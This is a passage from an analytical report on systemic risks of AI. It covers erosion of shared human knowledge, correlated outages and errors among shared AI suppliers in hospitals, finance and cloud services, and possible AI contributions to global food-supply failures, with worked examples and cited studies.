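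Helping people share what they learn has no such drawback. In the model, a larger community always has more general knowledge and can tolerate better AI, although in very large communities this tolerance grows only with the logarithm of community size. AI may be a poor way to pool knowledge if it learns from beliefs it has already influenced. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model to show that an AI system which updates too quickly on people's beliefs cannot reliably improve them, and that specialised local systems do better than a single global one.

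### Are people sharing less knowledge?

The best evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi report a study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that the number of questions fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release. They measured this fall against similar websites and places with restricted access to ChatGPT, so a general decline in such forums is unlikely to explain it.

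People also read and wrote less on Wikipedia about topics where ChatGPT is a good substitute for an encyclopedia, according to research by Lyu and colleagues that Acemoglu and colleagues cite.

Both findings support the first part of the argument, that people contribute less to a public source when AI can answer their questions privately. They do not show that anyone knows less. Programmers may be sharing the same solutions in company documents or private chats, which were not in the study's data, and some of the missing questions may have been duplicates. The fall is also far smaller than the 98% drop in effort in the worked example, though the two figures measure different things. Activity on Stack Overflow has continued to decline since the study.

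*Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary of the model by the MIT Stone Center, which also published the model, calls this evidence "suggestive". The rest of the argument is unsupported, because nobody has shown that the loss of public answers leaves later programmers worse informed, or that being worse informed makes them learn less.

Kallel and El Louadi propose a way to measure how strongly people respond to AI tools. Companies introduce these tools at different times, so researchers could compare how much their staff publish before and after each launch. They would also have to follow private channels and track how many people stop contributing altogether. Even then, they would mostly measure the short-term response, while collapse depends on what people do over many years.

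They also suggest a test that fits the original model less well. They expect AI advice to become less accurate as the human knowledge behind it shrinks, and count it against the theory if accuracy doesn't fall. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' equations, the AI's precision never changes, and its advice becomes useless because people no longer have the general knowledge to apply it.

### Who would go on learning?

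Everyone in the model learns only to make a better decision now. Kallel and El Louadi mention other reasons real people learn, including curiosity, professional pride, reputation, licences and the fear of being sued. A surgeon who must pass an exam will study for it however good the hospital's AI is. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory training makes effort less responsive to AI and collapse less likely, so the danger would be greatest in fields without such requirements.

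The model also leaves out older people. In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins draws on the anthropological theory that humans evolved to live long past childbearing age partly because grandmothers helped to raise the young. Senior experts play a similar role when they teach, review and correct. Their reward comes from the people they help and from their reputation, so AI advice would not remove their reason to contribute. Robbins therefore argues that even a few such people would keep knowledge from falling to zero.

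The mathematics supports this. If curious people, teachers or institutions add a fixed amount to the stock of knowledge every period, the stock can no longer settle at zero. The next table adds this amount to the worked example, again with α = 1.2 and τA = 1. For comparison, people's ordinary effort added about 4.7 before AI arrived.

| Fixed amount added each period | Level at which X settles | Chance that a decision succeeds |
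|---|---|---|
| 0 | Falls towards 0 | Falls towards 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 47% |
| 1 | 1.58 | 67% |
| 4.6 | 2.58 | 75% |

A very small contribution prevents complete collapse, but people still make worse decisions than they did without AI, when they managed 61%. Adding about 0.47, a tenth of what people used to contribute, would be enough to match that 61%. If people would still contribute more than this for other reasons, AI leaves them better off in this example, even though they know less.

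But if never-skilling is common, there will be fewer experienced teachers, so Robbins's argument will weaken over the next few decades unless professions keep training successors.

AI could also free people to learn something more useful, or help them publish what they have learned. Kallel and El Louadi give the example of a doctor who uses AI to turn a difficult case into a published report. In the equations, this raises λG, so each hour of learning does more for everyone else. AI would have to raise λG nearly 70-fold to make up for the initial fall in effort in the worked example. With α = 2, doubling λG would be almost enough.

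History gives some reason for optimism. Socrates warned in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would make people forgetful, and Kallel and El Louadi list similar fears about printing, telephones and the internet. They think this record should make people less confident in new warnings, but accept that AI differs importantly from writing because it can do the reasoning itself rather than just store the results.

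### Could AI discover the knowledge instead?

In their basic model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. This is already untrue in some fields. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, has given biologists many new results.

An extension of the model allows for such discoveries by adding a term, τsyn, to the stock each period:

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λG·I·e(t) + τsyn) + Σ²

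τsyn works exactly like the fixed contributions in the table above. Any positive value rules out a complete collapse, but AI would have to supply about 4.6, nearly everything people used to contribute, to restore the old level of knowledge. More accurate personal advice would still reduce human effort. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that their main results hold as long as AI cannot fully replace human learning.

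AI may be close to doing that in mathematics. AI systems settled many long-open problems during 2026, and in October OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard some logic problems are for computers. In mathematics, τsyn is clearly well above zero, so a model that omits it is too pessimistic.

Other fields may not follow as quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues expect AI to create real knowledge mainly where a computer can check the answer, as with games and formal proofs. Finding out whether a batch of Fogbank is good enough, or whether a treatment works in frail patients, requires physical tests, which are slower and need people and equipment. AI might speed up these tests too, but its success in mathematics is weak evidence that it will.

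### Having knowledge and understanding it

A society can have a discovery that nobody understands. If an AI system wrote a correct proof that no mathematician could follow, and a program verified it, people could still rely on the result, but they could not explain it, adapt it to a new problem or notice that somebody had misapplied it.

So far, mathematicians have often caught up quickly. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days of OpenAI's result. In November, an AI system proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. Scott Aaronson wrote in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026) that human experts had worked through the proof and understood it. These experts had spent years training on problems that AI could not yet solve. Their success shows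 that people with such training can learn from AI, but the next generation may not get that training.

In the model, X measures how well people can judge the general situation, so an AI discovery adds to X only if people can use the discovery when they make decisions. But if an AI system has both the general knowledge and the specific advice and makes the whole decision itself, the result could be excellent even when X is zero. The collapse of human knowledge would then do little harm until the system failed or somebody needed to check it.

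In that situation, a library of AI discoveries would be of limited use without people who could apply it. Keeping such people can be cheaper than replacing them. RAND's *Sustaining the Ability to Design Nuclear Submarines* considered how the United States should handle a gap between submarine designs. In its main scenario, the cheapest option for the shipbuilder Electric Boat was to keep 800 workers employed through the gap. RAND added that even a combination of measures might preserve less skill than designing a real submarine. So a country that wanted people to be able to run a vital service without AI would probably have to let them do so regularly.

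## What happens when essential services depend on the same few AI systems?

People who can work without AI matter most where one AI system's failure would stop many essential services at once. AI use has spread very quickly, but few essential services depend on it that heavily yet. The large outages of the past two and a half years came mostly from ordinary software and power faults, and most ended within a day.

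### Use and dependence

OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that 1.2 billion people use its products every week. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Businesses in general are further behind, with about 20% of enterprises in the European Union using at least one AI technology in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

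Essential services use AI widely, though the best counts date from 2024. In a US government survey that year, 71% of hospitals had predictive AI in their electronic records. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found that 75% of British financial firms used AI, and that three suppliers made up 44% of the AI model providers the firms named. By 2026, many financial firms were building AI into "live, core processes", according to Eurofi's *Scaling AI in the EU financial sector* (2026). US federal agencies listed more than 1,700 uses of AI at the end of 2024. Power grid operators use AI mainly for forecasting, such as how much electricity solar panels will produce.

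None of these figures measures dependence, because a service can use AI and still run without it. A hospital that loses a tool for predicting which patients will get worse can still treat them, and code that Claude has written keeps running when Claude is down. Only 2% of the AI uses in the British survey made decisions without human involvement. To measure dependence, someone would have to switch off the AI and see how long the service kept going and how much worse it became. Hardly anyone publishes such tests, so the best evidence comes from accidental outages.

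### How a shared supplier changes the odds

Suppose ten essential services each fail on 1% of days. If the failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail on the same day is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. That would happen about once in 270 quadrillion years, about 20 million times the age of the universe.

Suppose ten services each have a 1% chance of failing on any given day. They all use the same AI supplier, and 5% of each one's failures come from faults at that supplier that stop all ten. The chance that they all fail together is then at least 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 per day, or about once every 2,000 days. Adding ten more services with the same supplier would not make a joint failure rarer. Safety engineers use this kind of calculation for nuclear plants, where several emergency pumps may share a design flaw.

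A backup supplier helps a great deal if it is independent of the main supplier. The last row of the table covers the case where both rent computers from the same cloud company, which causes a tenth of the main supplier's faults.

| Arrangement | Chance per day that all ten services fail | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| No shared cause | 10⁻²⁰ | 270 quadrillion years |
| One shared supplier | 0.0005 | 5.5 years |
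| Independent backup supplier that fails on 1% of days | 0.000005 | 550 years |
| Backup supplier on the same cloud | about 0.000055 | 50 years |

These percentages are invented, and real suppliers rarely tell customers enough to estimate the actual ones. The calculation also treats a ten-minute failure the same as a ten-week one. It shows that joint failures can be fairly common, but not that they would be catastrophic.

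### Algorithmic monoculture

A shared AI system can also do harm while it is running normally. If it misjudges a loan applicant, every bank that relies on it may reject that person. Researchers call this shared reliance algorithmic monoculture, after the planting of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can make things worse even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the people it replaces. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, one after the other, and each can use its own evaluator or a shared algorithm. If the firms use separate evaluators, the second may spot a good candidate whom the first overlooked, but if both use the algorithm, the second repeats the first one's mistake.

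For example, suppose three candidates are worth 1, 0.5 and 0 to a firm. Suppose also that, under a standard model of ranking errors, each firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. If both firms use their own evaluators, each can expect to hire someone worth 0.621. If one firm switches to the algorithm, its expected value rises to 0.638 and the other firm's falls to 0.614. The other firm can then improve its result by switching too, which leaves both with 0.618. The loss is tiny in this example, but neither firm would gain by switching back alone.

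In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues looked for this effect in data by comparing how often every system failed the same person with how often this would happen by chance. If two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of applicants, they would both wrongly reject the same 1% by chance. If they both wrongly reject the same 5%, joint failures are five times as common as expected by chance. Systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, but the results for systems built on the same underlying model were mixed.

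Buying AI systems from different companies does not remove the risk that they will make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random mistakes on a question with four options would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people's mistakes would also match more often than chance. Newer models may also differ from those in the study. Still, the result suggests that a second supplier protects a bank better against an outage than against both systems making the same mistake.

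### What the real outages were like

The worst recent failure began on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update. Its software was set to read 21 inputs but received only 20, and Windows computers crashed when it tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then many machines could not start properly, and technicians had to repair large numbers of them by hand.

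The October 2025 fault at Amazon Web Services was in the automation that updates its internet addresses. One program overwrote a new set of addresses with an old one, and another then deleted the old set, so computers could no longer find an important database. Amazon fixed the addresses in under three hours, but clearing the backlog took much of the day.

The table gives the companies' own accounts of cause and duration for 2024 and 2025. The two cost estimates come from Parametrix and CyberCube, which analyse technology risk for insurers.

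| Failure | Cause | Reach and cost | Recovery | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Faulty security update | 8.5 million computers; $5.4 billion in losses at large US companies | About 99% of machines within ten days | None |
| Amazon Web Services, October 2025 | Conflicting address updates | Thousands of companies; insured losses of $38 million to $581 million | About 15 hours | None |
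| Microsoft Azure, October 2025 | Faulty configuration change | Airlines, shops and Microsoft's own services; cost unclear | More than 8 hours | None |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Oversized file crashed its traffic software | Many websites, including ChatGPT; cost unclear | Mostly 3 hours, fully about 6 | The file fed a machine-learning model, but the model did not cause the crash |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, September 2026 | Separate faults, according to the companies | Users in many countries; cost unclear | About 2 to 3.5 hours | AI services failed, but there is no evidence that AI caused it |
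| Google Cloud in London, October 2026 | Power fault | 38 products, with trouble at several banks; cost unclear | Nearly 8 hours | None reported |

The September 2026 outage was probably the year's most serious at AI providers because three of the largest went down at nearly the same time. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports that OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure problem, while SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. *Global AI Blackout* (Tiwari, 2026) reports more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT in the United States and 2,800 in India. Most affected users probably did not complain, so complaint counts are a poor measure of how many people lost access.

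The reported outage times overlap by at least half an hour, so a company that used ChatGPT and kept Claude as its backup could have lost both at once. SpaceXAI apologised to "impacted compute partners", which shows that the fault affected other companies that use its computers. But according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*, the providers have identified no common cause.

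The likelihood that the three services failed together by chance depends heavily on the assumptions. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* had recorded 22 ChatGPT incidents in the previous 12 months, averaging about an hour each. If three services each had 22 one-hour outages a year at random times, all three would be down at once only about once in 2,400 years, which would make a shared cause look almost certain. If the outages lasted three hours and happened only during a 40-hour working week, when demand is high and engineers are changing things, all three would be down at once about once in 15 years. One outage could also cause another if users switch to a rival service and overload it.

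NoCrash's *Claude / Anthropic outage* (2026), a page by a company that sells monitoring tools, lists a much longer incident with Claude, from 7 to 13 October. The page does not give the number of people or functions affected. Providers sometimes keep an incident open while most requests are succeeding, so these dates do not show that Claude was unavailable for six days.

*Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian technology magazine *Monitor*, remarks that, surprisingly, the world did not stop during the September outage. This is good evidence that essential services could survive a few hours without the main chatbots in September 2026, but much weaker evidence about a month-long outage or a future in which hospitals and banks have built the same models into everything they do.

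### How one error could spread through finance

Finance is a useful example because firms watch the same prices, borrow from one another and can act within milliseconds. Suppose ten investment funds each own $10 billion of shares, and every $1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.5%. If one fund's AI model misreads a news report and the fund sells $2 billion of shares, the price falls by 1%. If all ten funds use the same model and make the same mistake, they sell $20 billion and the price falls by 10%.

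The fall then forces other investors to sell. Another fund has $10 billion of shares, bought with $2 billion of its own money and $8 billion of loans. Its lenders insist that its shares be worth no more than five times its own money. After a 10% fall, the shares are worth $9 billion and the fund has $1 billion left of its own, so it may hold only $5 billion of shares. It has to sell $4 billion, which lowers the price by another 2% and may force somebody else to sell. After the original 1% fall, it would have had to sell only $0.4 billion. (These numbers are also invented, and real prices do not respond so evenly.)

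Errors in a shared lending model would cause harm more slowly. If the model underestimated the risk of a certain kind of loan, many banks would make too many of those loans and lose money at the same time. If an update made it too cautious, the same businesses could be refused loans by every bank. Bank staff might not notice either problem, because rival banks would be getting the same answers.

AI systems may not all behave like this. Digital Watch's *European Central Bank examines systemic risks linked to AI-driven finance* describes simulated markets in which researchers compared agents built on language models with agents that learned by trial and error. The language-model agents coordinated less but were harder to predict. Their lower coordination weakens the case that language models would all sell at once, though simulated trading is a poor guide to how firms would use these models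 with real money.

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 shows how automated trading can quickly amplify a fall in prices. According to a joint report by two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to American shares, worth about $4.1 billion. The program sold at a pace equal to 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of the price. High-speed traders bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.

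In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The Dow Jones share index fell by almost 1,000 points during the day, and some shares briefly traded for a penny. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. Buyers returned, and most prices recovered within about 20 minutes.

These were simple programs rather than modern AI, and the traders were not all using the same one. The pause worked because it gave people with different views time to notice that prices were absurdly low. A pause might work less well if most buyers used models with the same error, since they would still misjudge prices when trading resumed. But markets now have more automatic safeguards than in 2010, and exchanges can cancel obviously mistaken trades. A crash that lasted an afternoon would be far from a global catastrophe.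 A financial failure would cause mass deaths only if it stopped people paying for food, fuel and medicine for a long time in many countries.

### What financial authorities have said

Central banks were discussing these dangers before most firms had adopted generative AI. In *The rise of artificial intelligence* (European Central Bank, 2024), Leitner, Singh and colleagues warned that widespread use could increase herding, and that concentrated suppliers could become too big to fail. In April 2025 the Bank of England added that many firms could misjudge the same risks if they relied on models with a common weakness. In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti and colleagues summarise a December 2025 report for the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU's watchdog for the financial system as a whole. They acknowledge that AI's wider economic effects remain uncertain.

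The warnings became more specific in August 2026, when the Financial Stability Board (2026), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, published a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey. His most immediate concern was that advanced AI would help attackers, which is a form of misuse. But he also asked firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies", as the ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports, and to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed.

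The International Monetary Fund has warned that a cyberattack that hit many institutions at once could stop payments and force firms to sell assets in a hurry, according to the Financial Times' *IMF warns new AI models risk ‘systemic’ shock to finance*. An accidental fault in shared software could have the same effects.

An October 2026 speech, *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*, used that month's Google Cloud failure as an example. The speaker was the head of the EU body that deals with failing banks. The fault in London had disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the digital bank Revolut. EconoTimes' *A Power Event Affected 38 Products in Google Cloud’s London Region* (2026) reports that 27 Revolut services were partly unavailable in Singapore, so a power fault in one city affected customers on another continent. (Lloyds and HSBC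 also had problems that day, but reported them separately.)

In November a European Central Bank paper argued that firms using the same AI technology could be exposed to the same risks even if they used it for different tasks. It called for better data on who uses which AI systems. Authorities still know little about this. *AI Is Now a Financial Stability Problem* (elmerdata, 2026) reports that the Financial Stability Board described their monitoring as at an early stage. The authorities' warnings are informed judgements about what could happen, and no central bank has shown that a shared AI model has caused a market-wide fall.

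### Would a large outage end quickly?

The best argument against this route to catastrophe is that services came back every time. Engineers could undo the bad update or restore the power, companies had strong reasons to hurry, and customers put up with delays. None of the six failures came close to a global catastrophe.

The record is too short to rule out a much longer outage. ChatGPT's 22 incidents total about 22 and a half hours, so none lasted a full day. Even if future incidents resemble these, 22 short ones only show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about one in eight would last longer than a day. Engineers know more about these systems than this calculation assumes, but some long outages would have causes that do not appear in the record.

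AI may also shorten outages by helping engineers find faults, though how much it helps depends on how much of the outage is spent on diagnosis. In September, Anthropic identified its problem within 15 minutes but took nearly three hours to install the fix, according to Monitor, so a faster diagnosis would have saved little time. After the CrowdStrike update, someone often had to repair each machine in person. AI agents could still speed up software repairs and catch many faults before they cause harm, provided the agents do not run on the system that has failed.

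Several things could make an outage last for weeks:

- The fault destroys equipment that takes months to replace, such as large transformers or AI chips.
- The repair depends on what has failed. A data centre needs electricity, for example, while the power company needs the data centre to run its grid. Facebook's engineers had a milder version of this problem in 2021, when an outage also disabled their own tools.
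- The fault corrupts records, and the backups contain the same errors. The October speech describes a bank that is losing deposits but can no longer tell how much money it has.
- The supplier goes bankrupt, or a government forbids it to serve foreign customers, so there is nothing to repair.
- Many services fail together and compete for the same engineers and spare parts.

In all these cases, staff could gain time by taking over by hand, but some may have lost the skill. The deadliest failure would probably be a long loss of power or communications that also stopped food distribution. Today's AI suppliers could cause such a failure only if power grids and communications networks could not run without them, and there is little sign of that yet.

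### What backup rules require

Financial firms have some of the strictest rules on preparing for disruptions. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires most of them to keep spare computing capacity, test their continuity plans and prepare to leave any supplier that supports a critical function. In November 2025, European supervisors named 19 suppliers as critical, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which puts them under direct oversight. Since March 2025, British banks have had to show that they can keep disruption to important services within limits they set themselves, even in severe but plausible scenarios.

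Rules made specifically for AI are weaker. In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board published 12 "sound practices" for AI in finance, the last of which is that firms should manage their dependence on AI suppliers and plan for business continuity. John Schindler, the Board's secretary general, described the 12 as a flexible toolkit rather than minimum standards. A recital in the EU's AI Act, quoted by Uuk and colleagues, lists disruptions of critical sectors and chain reactions affecting an entire city among the dangers, but a recital explains the purpose of a law and does not oblige anyone to have a backup.

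Outside finance, US health privacy rules require hospitals to back up patient data and plan how to protect it in an emergency. Backups would save the records but not replace an AI system that interprets them. North American grid operators must be able to move to backup control facilities within two hours, and the main and backup facilities must not depend on each other. This protects them well against a fire or a local power cut, but the two facilities can run the same software, and a flaw in it could stop both. To guard against that, an operator would need different software at the backup facility or staff who regularly run the grid without the software.

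## Could AI cause a global failure of the food supply?

Farmers, food companies and shops are using more AI, so a fault in it could leave people hungry even when there is enough food. No study has shown AI alone causing a global food failure. Some researchers describe how AI could help start one or make one worse, but the best estimates of the damage come from models of other disasters, such as a solar storm that destroys power grids.

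### What would count as a global food failure?

Wescombe, García Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *It's time to consider Global Catastrophic Food Failures*, define a global catastrophic food failure as food shortages that overwhelm governments and companies, so that only extraordinary measures would help. It would start quickly, last for several years and affect at least 5–10% of the world's food supply. They name four kinds of trigger:

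- a volcanic eruption, nuclear war or asteroid impact that blocks sunlight;
- extreme weather that ruins harvests in several major farming regions at once, with losses above 10%;
- the collapse of a major Atlantic ocean current, which could eliminate half of the areas where wheat and maize grow;
- disruptions to trade and to supplies of fertiliser, fuel and machinery, which could cut production of staple crops by up to 40%.

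AI is not one of the four triggers. The Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), where several of the researchers work, does list it beside climate change, war, volcanoes and pandemics in a summary of the paper. ALLFED's *Catastrophic risks to food* warns that more powerful AI makes cyberattacks on infrastructure a growing danger, but those would be misuse. An accidental AI failure would fit best under the last trigger.

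The global food supply has not failed since good records began. *The largest crop production shocks* (Jehn, Mulhall and colleagues, 2026) compares each country's harvests from 1961 to 2023 with its long-term trend. In countries' worst years, harvests fell an average of 29% below trend, most often because of drought or other bad weather. World production fell more than 5% below trend only once in those 63 years, because a bad harvest in one place usually coincides with better ones elsewhere. To cause a global food failure, AI would have to do more damage than any drought, war or economic crisis in that period.

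### Where AI acts between field and shop

On farms, AI either gives advice or controls machines. CAST, an American agricultural science organisation, gives the example of John Deere's See & Spray, which recognises weeds and sprays herbicide only where it finds them. Algorithms also control drip irrigation and steer tractors and harvesters, according to an article in The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public.

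After the harvest, food companies use AI to forecast demand, decide which shipments go first and manage stock. Mohammed Alzuhair, a doctoral candidate at Durham University, says in Down To Earth's *Replacing humans with machines is leaving truckloads of food stranded and unusable* that official reviews have found such tools at most stages of the British food system.

AI use on farms is growing but still low. In a survey of 5,500 farmers in ten countries, 17% used generative AI for farm tasks and very few used robots (Hirtzer, 2026, *Farmers Are Embracing AI More Than Any Other Tech, McKinsey Says*). The figure for generative AI is 23% in North America (Burnette, 2026, *AI Use Grows Among Farmers, but Trust Remains Low*). A marketing firm's survey found that 75% of American farmers and ranchers had used tools such as ChatGPT, but that includes people who have only tried one (Little Apple Post,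 2026, *Survey*).

The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) survey *Technology Use (Farm Computer Usage and Ownership)* (2025) found that 22% of US farms used precision agriculture in 2025, down from 27% in 2023. The term covers satellite-guided steering, electronic tags and robotic milking, so some of it involves no AI. Larger farms use more of it. In 2023, 70% of large crop farms and 52% of midsize ones had automatic steering, according to Agri Marketing's *USDA Reports Precision Agriculture Use Increases With Farm Size*. The share of food grown with these tools is therefore probably larger than the share of farms that use them.

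Many farmers also doubt that AI is useful to them. RFD-TV's *Farmers Remain Cautious About AI as USDA Puts It to Work* describes a survey in which 52% saw no benefit from AI and other data-driven tools. Nearly two-thirds said a lack of labour, equipment or time sometimes made the tools' recommendations hard to follow, and another 22% said this happened often. If farm AI stopped working tomorrow, most farmers could carry on as they do now. Warehouses and hauliers may depend more on AI, but figures for them are harder to find.

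### How farm AI could go wrong

The researchers who wrote for The Conversation had assessed the risks of farm AI in the journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. They worry that AI will raise yields now but damage the land later. A system built to monitor soil nitrogen and maximise the next harvest will not account for anything else. It might apply too much fertiliser, herbicide and pesticide, polluting waterways and harming the soil, and farmers might not object while harvests were good.

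Conventional farming already does a lot of this kind of damage. Soil erosion alone costs the United States about $44 billion a year. A machine that sprays only weeds could reduce chemical use. The harm would also build up over years, giving people time to respond. It is therefore unlikely to cause a sudden food failure, though it could leave people with less to fall back on if another shock ruined a harvest.

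The researchers also considered what would happen if many farms relied on one system. Suppose the same software irrigates, fertilises and inspects a single crop over a huge area. A badly calibrated sensor or an error in the model could lead it to over-fertilise every field, damage the microbes in the soil and cause crops to fail on a large scale. The effect on the world's food depends on how widely people use the system and how much harm it does:

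Fall in world production = share of the world's crops under the system × share of those crops lost

An AI system that destroyed half the crop wherever farmers used it would have to control a tenth of the world's crops to cut world production by 5%. If it destroyed only a tenth of the crop, it would have to control half of the world's crops. No farm AI system is known to be used nearly that widely. Farmers in the two hemispheres also harvest at different times of year, so a disaster in one could warn farmers in the other.

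Machines could also react to one another's errors faster than people can follow, as in the flash crash of 2010. Crops take months to grow, so farmers would usually have time to step in. Ordering systems are more exposed to such errors. One company's AI might wrongly forecast a fall in demand and cancel deliveries, and its suppliers' systems might respond by cutting production. But shopkeepers would soon notice the empty shelves, and many could phone their suppliers.

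Criminals could cause similar failures on purpose, which would be misuse. In 2021 there were at least 40 malware and ransomware attacks on food manufacturers, processors and packagers in the United States. Daigle and Odd argue in *Cybersecurity and Food-System Resilience in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper, and that connected equipment lets the disruption spread. The same connections could also spread an accidental fault.

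AI could contribute to a food crisis even if it works perfectly. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (Schim van der Loeff, Bassi et al., 2019) describes a hypothetical AI platform that predicts a 20% fall in maize yields within five years in a region that grows a tenth of the world's maize. The loss would be only 2% of world production, but growers might hoard maize in the hope of higher prices, and governments might ban exports, as several did in 2008. Poor people in importing countries could then face a shortage much larger than 2%.

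This is a structural risk, but the example is hypothetical, and most of the harm in it comes from human decisions. The 2008 crisis happened without any such forecast. Five years' notice would also give governments time to build up stocks or help farmers switch crops, so the effect depends on who gets the forecast and what they do with it.

### Food that nobody can release

Alzuhair describes how the food supply could fail even after a good harvest. Companies now track food through databases and automated approval systems. If these cannot confirm a shipment, nobody can legally distribute, insure or sell the food. In one scenario, workers load the lorries but the release codes fail, so the drivers wait. Within days, the stock records no longer match what is on the shelves. After about 72 hours, staff have to take over from the automated systems, but their employers may have abolished the paper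 procedures and stopped training anyone to use them.

Down To Earth cites a 2021 ransomware attack on JBS, the world's largest meat company, which stopped work at processing plants even though the animals, staff and buildings were all available. Some Australian farmers managed to override the systems. It also cites more recent cyberattacks on American grocery and food distribution networks, which took down online ordering and delayed deliveries while food was still in stock.

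These incidents show that a computer failure can stop food from moving, which is the first step of the argument. But all of them were deliberate attacks on computer systems, none caused a famine, and there is no sign that an AI system failed in any of them. The 72-hour figure is also poorly sourced, because Alzuhair attributes it only to "previous incidents". Alzuhair calls the scenario a stress test rather than a prediction.

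The scenario also assumes that people keep following the usual rules. A government facing hunger could suspend the requirement for digital approval, and a shop could sell tins without a working stock system. Bypassing the rules would be harder for food that can become unsafe, such as meat, because inspectors may need the missing records to know where it came from or how long it has been warm.

### What would happen to harvests and trade?

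The most detailed studies of a long failure assume something much worse than a software fault. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) models crop yields after a worldwide loss of electricity. It considers four causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, a solar storm, coordinated cyberattacks, and a pandemic so deadly that people stop going to work.

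They first measured how yields around the world vary with irrigation, nitrogen, pesticides and machinery, after allowing for climate and soil. They then removed the inputs that depend on industry. In the first year, farmers still have enough diesel, because world stocks (equivalent to 147 million tonnes of oil) exceed the 111 million tonnes of fuel that farming uses in a year. But they have only about an eighth of the usual nitrogen fertiliser, and electric irrigation pumps have stopped. From the second year, no fuel, factory-made fertiliser or pesticide is left.

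| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

These four crops supply 57% of the calories people eat. Yields eventually fall by almost 48% in North America and Oceania, and some areas of the world could lose up to 75%. Africa loses less, about 26% on average, because many of its farmers use fewer industrial inputs.

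Because the model compares different places, some of the effect it attributes to fertiliser may come from other advantages that well-equipped farmers have. It also implies that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, which is hard to believe. Moersdorf and colleagues think they probably underestimated the losses, because they lacked the data to include improved crop varieties. They also assume that some transport still works.

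Importing countries would suffer from failures elsewhere. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) applied the later-year losses to a model of trade in the same four crops. Most countries lost 25–50% of their imports. Groups of countries that trade heavily with one another mostly stayed together, but a few countries, including the United Kingdom, Senegal and the Democratic Republic of Congo, might have to find entirely new partners. After a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with smoke blocking sunlight, most countries in the model lost 50–100% of their imports.

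The trade model probably understates the danger to importers, because it cuts a country's exports by the same percentage as its harvest. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls by 30%, to 70 tonnes, in the model it exports 21 and keeps 49. A real government might well ban exports and keep all 70.

Even so, harvests could halve without half the world starving. Only 55% of the calories in the world's crops now reach people directly, and much of the rest feeds animals. If production fell by 45% and people ate everything left, they would get as many calories from crops as they do today, but much less meat and milk. Governments would have to divert the feed quickly and share food across borders, probably while communications were failing. The death toll would depend heavily on how well they did this.

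AI could cause losses on this scale only by stopping power or industry across much of the world for more than a year. A fault that wrecked large electrical transformers might do so, since replacements take one to two years to make. Neither study examines whether an AI fault could cause that damage, so their figures show how bad the outcome could be but not how likely AI is to cause it.

### How long could a country hold out?

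A halt in distribution differs from a bad harvest because the food still exists. The 2026 study by Jehn and colleagues cites estimates that the world's food stocks would last just under a year if production stopped. Stocks in Africa and parts of Asia would last about six months. If production stopped when wheat stocks were at their lowest, the wheat would run out in two to three months.

Take a country with six months of food in store. A digital failure blocks some of its new supplies, but staff can still hand out what is in the warehouses. The stock then lasts:

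Months of cover = months of stock ÷ (1 − share of normal supply still arriving)

| Share of normal supply still arriving | Six months of general stocks last | Wheat stocks at their lowest last |
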